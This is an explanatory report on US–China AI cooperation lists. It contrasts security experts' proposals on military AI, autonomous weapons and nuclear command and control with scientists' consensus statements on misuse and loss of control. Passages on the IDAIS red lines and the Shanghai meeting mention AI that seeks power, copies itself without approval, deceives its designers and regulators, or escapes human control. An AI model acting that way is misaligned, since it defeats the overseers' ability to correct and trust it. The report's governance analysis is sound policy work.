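# Military AI and nuclear command and control in lists of AI cooperation areas

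## What are AI cooperation lists, and which military uses are in dispute?

In early 2024 two groups of Chinese and Western experts published their views on what states should agree about artificial intelligence (AI). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that national-security specialists from the Washington think tank and from Tsinghua University in Beijing agreed that humans must keep control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from scientists who met in Beijing that March for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), set five red lines, none of which covers nuclear launch. They rule out AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps people design weapons of mass destruction, carries out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceives its designers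 and regulators.

Both texts are cooperation lists, meaning published sets of AI topics on which the writers urge rival states to talk, do research or make rules together. Former officials, military officers and scholars of international security write most of the lists that can be called security-dialogue proposals. These usually begin with military AI, which armed forces use for anything from logistics and intelligence to targeting and weapons. AI researchers from several countries write scientist consensus documents, which usually cover the testing of powerful models, their misuse by criminals or terrorists, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. These documents devote little space, and often none, to how states use AI in war.

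### Who writes the lists, and for whom

Some lists come from meetings and others from research. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and looked for risks that both countries treat in similar ways. They found the strongest agreement on two fairly mundane risks: users who know too little about the system, and systems that fail to perform as required. None of their eight risk categories covers military uses of AI. Weapons appear only under "dangerous capabilities", which covers models that could replicate themselves or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or mass persuasion. The absence of military uses partly reflects the sample, since they deliberately left out think-tank reports and international declarations,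 where the security experts publish. They also caution that common ground on a topic does not make it the most valuable one to discuss.

The proposals are unusually specific about who should discuss each topic. Governments would discuss how to test models for capabilities that matter to national security and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. Standards bodies such as ISO would address the reliability of commercial products and avoid national security. An industry coalition would include Chinese companies in its work on labelling AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

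Scientist consensus documents are often addressed to companies and funders as well as to states. The Beijing signatories asked AI developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. Singapore convened a scientific exchange in May 2026 to draw private and public money into safety research, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Fudan University, Huawei and the Japan AI Safety Institute. The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, addressed governments more directly. Its signatories called on states to work together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Companies and research funders could carry out much of this agenda, but only a government can change how its own armed forces use AI.

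*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, where parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue a common goal separately, and collaboration, where they do the work jointly. Its example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent without any joint effort to act on it, and its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under these definitions, their affirmation (the 2024 statement, from here on) counts as coordination.

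A list's weight depends on the kind of talks that produced it. Track I means official talks between governments, such as the US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track II means unofficial talks between experts who cannot commit their governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are Track II, and Siddiqui and colleagues put IDAIS there too. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, uses "Track 1.5" for meetings that mix government representatives with outside experts. The boundary is not always clear. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that British government officials were among the 24 people who signed the Beijing red lines, which fits poorly with a strict definition of Track II.

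An unofficial list has no force until someone in government takes it up. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes the usual routes as confidential briefings and memos for officials, or speeches and newspaper articles for everyone else. The IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after drafting them. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and once worked in government, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the lack of official standing is useful because experts can try out an overlap in policy while governments keep "total deniability". He also argued that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour dialogues of their own.

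A readout is a government's published account of a meeting, and it may differ from the other side's. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary, non-binding step meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test. Brookings hoped that official talks would lead to new measures of this kind for military AI.

### Four uses of AI that often run together

Even careful writers are imprecise about what the military items on these lists refer to. Bucknall and colleagues wrote that Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to maintain human control over nuclear use and to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) includes only the first commitment, plus a general sentence on developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The difference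 is large, because the decision to launch is separate from the systems around it. Autonomous conventional weapons and AI that helps someone else design a weapon are two further categories.

In the United States, the President has the authority to use nuclear weapons. If officers report that missiles appear to be on their way, the President can order a strike, wait, or do nothing. The issue for a cooperation list is whether software may ever give that order in the President's place. Some members of Congress worry that it might, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

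**AI elsewhere in NC3.** Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must detect attacks, let leaders confer and plan, and carry orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos, even while the country is under attack. One of them, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, combines warning data from sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites, so that a fault in one kind of sensor cannot trigger an alarm by itself.

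One use of AI in NC3 would be a model that compares those radar and infrared data and gives officers a probability that the attack is real. This is an example of decision support, in which AI filters information, assesses a situation or recommends options while a person formally decides. The President would still decide whether to give the order, but would rely partly on the software's assessment. Warning and decision support are prominent enough candidates for AI that the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) takes them as its subject. General Anthony Cotton, as head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human "in the loop".

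So a promise to keep AI out of NC3 would cover far more systems than a promise that a human will make the launch decision. Official US policy falls between the two. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the executive branch's periodic statement of nuclear policy, committed the country to keeping a person involved in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Including "informing" extends the commitment somewhat beyond the order itself. The scope of these promises matters now because the Pentagon is replacing many parts of NC3. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernising the system would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

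**Autonomous conventional weapons.** The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". A recent example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites reports that the V2U can find, choose and strike a target without an operator, even where jamming cuts the radio link. Such weapons predate modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably met the same definition.

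The Pentagon separates these from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each engagement. The same drone could fall into either category if its owner changed that rule. A White House memorandum has since told the Pentagon to review and update its directive within 90 days. There is no internationally agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so two governments can endorse limits on "autonomous weapons" and have different machines in mind.

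The documents also seldom define "human control", which here means a person's effective power to make, refuse or stop a decision. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that states generally agree that human control over nuclear decisions is important but have no consensus on how to define it or put it into practice. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2016, American diplomats at the United Nations said this standard was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the circumstances.

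**Help with designing a weapon.** One concern is that a commercial chatbot could help someone with little training work out why an attempt to grow a virus keeps failing. techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI's o3, since superseded, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Three leading companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. It is less clear how much this raises the danger in the real world. The international experts behind the safety report stressed the practical barriers to making such weapons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

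Weapon design is a different kind of problem from the launch decision, NC3 and autonomous weapons. According to ASIS International, the experts classed biological and chemical risks as misuse, meaning that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The developer can test for that, train the model to refuse, or restrict access, and a government can require the developer to do so. None of these steps requires Washington or Beijing to give up anything in its arsenal. In the three military uses, the state itself is the user, and safeguards in commercial chatbots don't determine what it lets its generals delegate to software.

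The separation is imperfect. The IDAIS red line covers help to "actors" who design weapons of mass destruction, which read literally would include a government's own weapons laboratory. But even the broadest ban on such help would leave open who or what may launch an existing weapon.

The military uses also affect one another. SIPRI (2025) warned that AI outside nuclear systems can push a crisis towards nuclear use, for instance by shortening the time leaders have to decide. An autonomous conventional weapon that could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces would threaten that enemy's second strike, its ability to retaliate after being hit first, even if neither side used AI in NC3. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses NC3, second-strike credibility and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons under separate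 headings.

### Exceptions on both sides

The split between security experts and scientists is a tendency with many exceptions. In the same 2024 text that reported agreement on nuclear use, Brookings suggested that the two governments also discuss AI that helps people release dangerous pathogens or attack hospitals, dams and power grids. By 2026, Edelman was naming biological and cyber misuse by non-state actors as worries that the two countries share. These topics would also fit in an IDAIS statement.

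In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called for binding international red lines on AI. Jackson (2025) reported in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that their examples included a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

The two groups of authors also overlap. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the Beijing red lines alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues has 22 authors, including Bengio and researchers from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, two institutions better known for work on security and foreign policy. Its subject, technical safety research, places it with the scientists, though its authorship fits that group less clearly.

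## Which US–China proposals put military AI first, and why?

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has concentrated on military AI since its first meeting in October 2019. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, traced it to a Tsinghua forum that July, after which Brookings and Fu Ying, who chaired the centre, discussed talks on AI and national security. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, recalled two reasons for them. People in Washington and Beijing were speaking of an AI arms race, and he feared that each side would misread what the other was building. He also hoped that AI norms could begin between two powers and then spread, as he believed nuclear non-proliferation norms had.

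John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American team, and Fu led the Chinese one. Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under Biden, later headed the American side. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks. Brookings says the rounds were held in neutral countries, though the first took place in Beijing and the pandemic moved some rounds online. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026). CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) followed in June.

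### From the law of war to nuclear launch

The teams kept their discussions confidential for more than a year. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, then described an agenda with four parts:

- whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on their targets, or whether some places should be closed to them;
- how human oversight and proportionality, the legal rule against civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, could prevent unintended escalation;
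- what data militaries may use to train weapons, and whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's data so that a system mistakes civilian targets for military ones;
- what part the two countries should play in making international norms.

Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was unachievable and preferred to apply existing international law to them. The Chinese team suggested grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify the human role at each level.

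By the end of 2020, both teams had affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and both wanted further talks. None of these shared positions mentioned nuclear weapons. By April 2024, Brookings had reported the understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision on nuclear use.

Some of the work between those dates involved war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at the Hoover Institution, began with short hypothetical crises and moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The topics included accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation, and nuclear use. She wrote her scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident, which let the players treat it as a shared problem.

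Each side also wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most useful exercises, because a country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers has an incentive to rush its own systems into service. Meserole was judging a project he took part in, and Xiao acknowledged that tension between the governments had limited what the talks achieved.

### Two glossaries instead of one

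At the ninth round, in February 2024, the teams discussed six initial terms, including lethality, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons. They compared definitions the two governments' agencies had already published rather than negotiating common ones, and released parallel glossaries that August. As a precedent, Xiao cited the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, took ten years to produce.

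The Brookings and CISS papers define autonomous weapons differently, and a single definition would have hidden that disagreement. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons that select their own targets even if an operator can override them. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government working paper that divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate.

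An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics: it can kill, it operates without human involvement throughout the mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns in ways humans can't predict. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control and people can intervene at any time.

Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself but obeys a recall signal would be an autonomous weapon. The Chinese prohibition wouldn't cover it, because someone can stop it. Read literally, the Chinese text prohibits only weapons with all five characteristics, and few generals would want a weapon that attacks regardless of target and can't be called off. A joint promise to ban "autonomous weapons" could therefore restrict China very little.

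The two teams also understood "meaningful human control" differently. The American glossary requires informed and conscious decisions by operators, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. The Chinese experts noted that scholars coined the phrase and that it isn't an official military term. They took it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike. An operator who clicks "confirm" with no time to check might meet the Chinese wording but not the American one, while a commander who sends a well-tested weapon into an area without approving each target might meet only the American one.

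### Specific measures for the two militaries

Members of both teams later moved from defining terms to recommending what the governments should do. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson examined how an AI failure or a government's use of AI could start a military crisis that each side's response then makes worse. She considered three ways to choose what to regulate first: by the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness, by the number of scenarios experts can foresee, or by how soon a technology will be ready for military use. All three have serious gaps. For example, there is no accepted method for estimating the probabilities. She saw no basis for trusting one over the others.

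Kahl's response to Sisson contains the most concrete list to come out of the dialogue. He suggested that the two countries explore:

- a shared classification of failures and incidents;
- common definitions of dangerous actions, such as the accidental or intentional disruption of a system;
- an exchange of principles for testing military AI, with documents about the process but no code;
- advance notice of peacetime exercises that involve AI, such as drone swarms, and an account afterwards of the safety lessons;
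- a standard way to communicate when an AI-enabled platform does something unintended;
- a promise not to fake or manipulate official communications with AI, along with agreed checks on voice and text;
- a promise that a human will authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as one side's fighters intercepting the other's aircraft;
- a promise, added to the 2024 statement, not to use AI to interfere with the other country's NC3.

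The NC3 promise would restrict attacks on the other side's systems. It would not stop either country from putting AI into its own.

Sun Chenghao of CISS also replied to Sisson. He wanted strict human approval or supervision in nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attack, but would let some surveillance and logistics systems run without it. The steps he proposed included advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations.

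Xiao would start with easier topics. She wanted each government to identify the areas too sensitive for cooperation, and then both to work together on AI safety principles, best practices and capacity-building. The participants agree that military AI is important, but disagree on whether governments should begin with it.

### Proposals from outside the dialogue

Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, wrote *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They examined five ways military AI could increase "strategic risks", by which they meant a higher risk of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. Wang, in *China’s military AI advances likely to raise risk of US conflict*, reported that CNAS wanted Washington to hold back Beijing's progress in military AI and also negotiate with it to reduce risk.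 These aims conflict. Xiao described American technology restrictions as one cause of the mistrust that makes such negotiations hard.

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also combines confidence-building measures with "assertive negotiations". It recommends keeping talks on banning certain autonomous weapons or AI capabilities separate from efforts to limit China's nuclear arsenal. Presumably the AI talks could then continue if the nuclear talks stalled.

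*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) fits this group least well because it proposes no specific limits on military AI. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison wanted Biden and Xi to meet privately and explain how they saw the dangers, what they were doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how they kept their companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them, and formal negotiations would later aim for an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Within the United States, Kissinger and Allison wanted a national commission to propose safeguards such as tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. Much of this agenda would suit the AI scientists, but Kissinger and Allison argue from nuclear history, as the other security experts do.

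### The case for putting military AI first

The security experts' main worry is a crisis that neither government wants. Allen warned that AI systems can rapidly escalate a conflict, and that those based on machine learning often fail in unexpected ways. Suppose an American drone fires on a Chinese patrol ship by mistake. Better testing in the United States could make this less likely, but if it happened, the outcome would depend on whether Beijing believed it was a mistake. A procedure for explaining the error is useful only if both sides have agreed to it beforehand.

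Another reason to put military AI first is that governments can give orders to their own armed forces, but have to work through companies to make a chatbot safer. Kissinger and Allison observed that companies were driving progress in AI, whereas governments had led the development of nuclear technology. Washington and Beijing could adopt all eight of Kahl's suggestions without changing how anyone develops a commercial model.

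A deal would also need few parties, at least at first. Kissinger and Allison counted only two AI superpowers and thought this gave them a narrow window to set guidelines. The argument is good for encounters between American and Chinese forces but much weaker for autonomous weapons in general, since Russia has the V2U and Israel had the Harpy decades ago. Even a binding US–China rule on nuclear launch would not cover the other seven nuclear-armed states.

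The experts then cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can limit weapons while still competing. The United States and the Soviet Union informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defences, and eventually reduced their arsenals. Kahl used the same history to argue that cooperation with China is conceivable despite the rivalry. But Kissinger and Allison conceded that nuclear weapons were physical objects that states could count, while the deployment of AI is hard to observe. So although the precedents show that enemies can make agreements, they don't show that enemies can enforce one about software.

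Allen also argued in 2020 for acting early, because most AI-enabled weapons were still immature and he expected governments to resist giup expensive capabilities once those were part of military plans. He cited cybersecurity as a warning, since serious debate there had started only after states had built and exploited the infrastructure. Some of that early opportunity has since passed. Sisson described both the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army as developing platforms that use AI. Rules about how to operate such systems now look easier to obtain than promises never to build them.

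### Verification, secrecy and cheap promises

Kahl explained why military AI is hard to regulate. An observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and software with military uses may also sit on civilian networks. An inspection thorough enough to find out could expose the inspected country's weaknesses or help the other side's spies.

Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team who had spent years in the military dialogue, had seen a similar problem in cyberspace. Governments spent years discussing norms for responsible behaviour there, but they couldn't verify compliance and accused one another of breaking the norms. He found AI safety more promising because it is more technical and nobody wants AI to get out of control. His view is close to the scientists' position.

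Kahl answered with what he called "no-regrets" measures, which are worth taking even if verifiable agreements remain out of reach. Some of his suggestions easily meet that standard. An American officer who uses the agreed procedure to report a malfunctioning drone will know whether the Chinese side responds. Satellites could partially verify notices of large exercises.

The promise of human authorisation is harder to verify. If a drone fires a missile, the other navy can't see whether a person approved the shot. Sun also warned that people nominally in control often give only formal approval and have little real chance to intervene. He thought states should be able to demonstrate their control and suggested keeping detailed records of AI errors, though an armed force would be reluctant to show these to a rival.

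Secrecy also makes the exchange uneven. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to an American commission, describes China's military applications as "still shrouded in secrecy". Schneider said the United States had published policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. Comparing public definitions and exchanging documents that contain no code reduces the risk to both sides, but can't make up for policies that one side hasn't published.

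The remaining objection is that governments will promise only what requires no sacrifice. Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser when the presidents made the 2024 statement, acknowledged in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it might sound easy to make. Xiao considered it a valuable precedent because it showed that security rivalry need not prevent agreement on matters of survival. Whether she is right depends largely on what follows. Kahl's pledge on NC3 would be a better test, since a military might want to disrupt an enemy's command systems in a war.

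### Lists with other priorities

Few of the security experts write only about weapons. Besides the pathogens and infrastructure attacks in its April 2024 list, Brookings discussed deepfakes at some length. It proposed that the governments consider how to trace a fake video that interferes in an election, how to label AI output, and whom to contact when a fake from one country spreads in the other. Kahl proposed that the two countries explore cooperation on loss of control over AI and its misuse by non-state actors alongside his military measures.

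Sun had also recommended a gentler start before the official talks of May 2024. In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, Sun and Liu (2024) advised the governments to begin with terminology, policy positions, talent and global governance. For practical cooperation, they suggested using AI in climate governance, drug control, crime prevention and counter-terrorism. They discussed weapons mainly in calling for updates to existing agreements, including the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This advice differs from Sun's later military proposals, perhaps because he was writing about how to open a new official channel.

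Siddiqui and colleagues did not recommend military AI as a topic, but that is weak evidence that it is a bad subject for talks, since the omission partly reflects which documents they chose. Overlap would also have been hard to find in military documents, given Schneider's complaint about how little China had published.

In another Track II dialogue, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry deliberately chose less sensitive subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a meeting the committee held with the China-U.S. Green Fund in Beijing that October. Its AI recommendations don't mention autonomous weapons or nuclear command. The participants wanted official talks on making the two countries' AI testing methods compatible, without requiring uniform standards.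 They also proposed joint research in fields such as healthcare, and a dialogue, shielded from disputes between the governments, in which leading laboratories and safety experts would discuss loss of control over AI.

Even so, one of their recommendations concerns what states do to each other. They wanted Washington and Beijing to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. Such an agreement would bind military and intelligence services, and it would face the same verification problem Lu described.

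## What do the scientists' documents say about weapons?

Security experts write mainly about weapons that governments control. In their joint texts, AI scientists usually write about dangers from people outside government, such as a terrorist who designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help or a criminal group that breaks into a power grid. The scientists also mention nuclear weapons, but mostly as a comparison.

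Eight documents from 2023 to 2026 fairly represent this literature. Five are IDAIS statements. The first, IDAIS (2023), came from a meeting near Oxford, and later dialogues took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Two are research agendas from conferences of more than 100 people: *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. The last is the International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and backed by 29 governments.

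In the table, "named" means the text mentions a use directly, and "implied" means a general rule or an example would cover it. Nuclear weapons mentioned only as a comparison don't count. "Other military use" includes help with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, which SIPRI describes as a newer part of the international debate, dating from about 2023.

| Document | Weapon design | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Autonomous weapons | Other military use by states | Nuclear launch or NC3 |
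|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, 2023 | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Implied | Absent |
| IDAIS Venice, 2024 | Implied | Implied | Named | Absent | Implied | Absent |
| IDAIS Shanghai, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IDAIS London, 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
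| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of the "absent" marks are more certain than others. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements are short enough to check line by line. The Shanghai row is based on the organisers' summary, which may omit a clause. For the two Singapore agendas and the Safety Report, "absent" means that the topic is not itself one of the main risks or research areas, though it could still appear in a passing example.

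Neither Singapore scope statement specifically excludes military use. Both cover only technical research and focus mostly on general-purpose AI, which they define, following the Safety Report, as systems that can do many kinds of task, such as language models. A language model that a navy used to plan strikes would therefore be the kind of system they cover. Target-recognition software built for a single missile would probably fall outside, since the 2026 edition rules out "narrow systems such as self-driving cars".

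### The Beijing red lines and a nuclear launch

The Beijing signatories began by citing nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI. They wrote that in the depths of the Cold War, coordination between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and that humanity needed to coordinate again, this time to prevent a catastrophe from AI misuse or loss of control. They said nothing more about the nuclear arsenals that remained after the Cold War.

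Their rule on weapons of mass destruction has two halves. The first, on help with design, leaves the launch of existing weapons untouched.

The second half forbids violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind governments, so a state laboratory that used AI to develop a nerve agent for war would presumably cross the line. The signatories included no equivalent for nuclear weapons. They didn't cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in any case recognises five nuclear-weapon states.

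The line on cyberattacks goes further into military affairs. According to IDAIS, no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out a cyberattack that would cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", with no exception for armed forces. A military program able to shut down an enemy's power grid without human direction would break the rule even if nobody ever used it, so the table marks other military use as implied. The same attack would not break the rule if a commander directed each step.

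An AI system could start a nuclear war without crossing any of the five lines. Suppose a government connects a language model to its missile-warning sensors and authorises it to fire when it calculates a 99% chance that an attack is under way. The model doesn't copy or improve itself. It hasn't sought power, because the government gave it the authority to fire. It hasn't helped to design a weapon, and firing a missile isn't a cyberattack. If the engineers and regulators understand what the model can do, it hasn't deceived them either.

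The rule against deception applies to systems that mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines. It would not cover a faulty warning model that gave a president a false alarm about missiles.

The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings. Their opening sentence also warns against unsafe "use" of AI, which can reasonably include an automated launch. The text therefore gives no reason to think that they would accept such a launch, but it contains no rule that a diplomat could cite against one.

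The proposed enforcement would also have little effect on an army. The signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, developers to prove that their systems were safe, and access to global markets to depend on whether a country's regulations met an international standard. Registration would show a government which advanced models existed inside its borders, but the government already knows what it has ordered for its own forces. Losing market access would matter little for a classified system that nobody intends to sell.

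### Venice, Shanghai and London

Later dialogues did not add a military rule. In Venice, participants worked on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), does not name any weapon, but it would require developers to show that their systems won't cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing. The table therefore marks weapon design, cyberattack and other military use as implied.

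The Venice signatories came closest to arms control when they discussed verification. They called for research into ways for one state to check another's safety claims, including its declarations of significant training runs. The checks might use independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories added that trusted verification had allowed states to make agreements before, despite geopolitical tension. They wanted methods that preserve privacy and security, which bears on Kahl's concern that inspecting military AI could expose the inspected country's weaknesses. But they proposed to verify the safety of advanced models, wherever those came from, and didn't discuss how armed forces use them.

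"Absent" still seems the fairer mark for NC3, though one phrase could cover it. The signatories suggested that monitoring after deployment might include reports on "the integration of AI in critical systems", and a nuclear warning network is critical in any ordinary sense. But they gave no examples, and the phrase comes from a passage on monitoring advanced models generally.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. IDAIS reports that the scientists asked for safety assurance from developers, "global verifiable red lines", and research into systems that are safe by design. The words "human control" in the Chinese title of their statement refer to people's control over an AI system. A launch system that fires exactly when its owners programmed it to is under control in this sense, even if no person makes the final decision.

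At the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai at the same time, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank also warned that people might misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

By the London meeting of April 2026, the scientists were writing at length about attacks. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), includes the meeting's full statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds in a legal compact. A model that reached a threshold would need testing before deployment, and its developer might have to delay its release. For biology, they wanted mandatory screening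 of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

The signatories wrote that dangerous capabilities had until recently been concentrated in states, and they objected to the spread of those capabilities. They didn't ask states to give up the ones they already had, so a government could follow every recommendation on cyberattacks while its military continued to develop AI for cyberattacks. The Beijing line on cyberattacks was broader because it covered every AI system, regardless of who owned it.

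A footnote defines the attackers differently in English and Chinese. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese version covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacking company that works for an intelligence service could therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Brookings and CISS published parallel glossaries because of differences like this.

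The signatories ask governments in only one sentence of the scientists' documents to restrain their own work that could produce weapons. They wanted states to invest in defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and said this research should avoid "advancing offensive capabilities as a byproduct". This sensible precaution concerns public-health and biodefence research more than the armed forces' use of AI.

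### What the Singapore research could do for a weapon

The Singapore agendas deal with weapons mostly through tests of models' knowledge. The 2025 edition recommends checking models for dual-use cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, and the 2026 edition adds radiological knowledge. The 2025 edition also mentions nuclear war, again as a measure of how serious the AI risk might be, by quoting an earlier public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

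The 2026 writers also sorted their priorities into policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, openly released models, and loss of control. None concerns armed forces. They mention autonomous weapons indirectly, suggesting that researchers use simulations to find out whether general-purpose vision models could enable "many actors to use and misuse autonomous drones". Those actors presumably include armed forces, but the writers seem worried about how many people might gain access to such drones. The table marks this as implied.

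Both editions take the idea of "areas of mutual interest" from Bucknall and colleagues. The 2025 edition describes these as research products and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. The 2026 edition is more cautious, describing them as work on which developers can collaborate with "minimal downside risks". Both editions compare AI companies with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua and one of the planners of the 2025 meeting, preferred a nuclear comparison. "Rival governments also don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries," he said in Euronews (2025).

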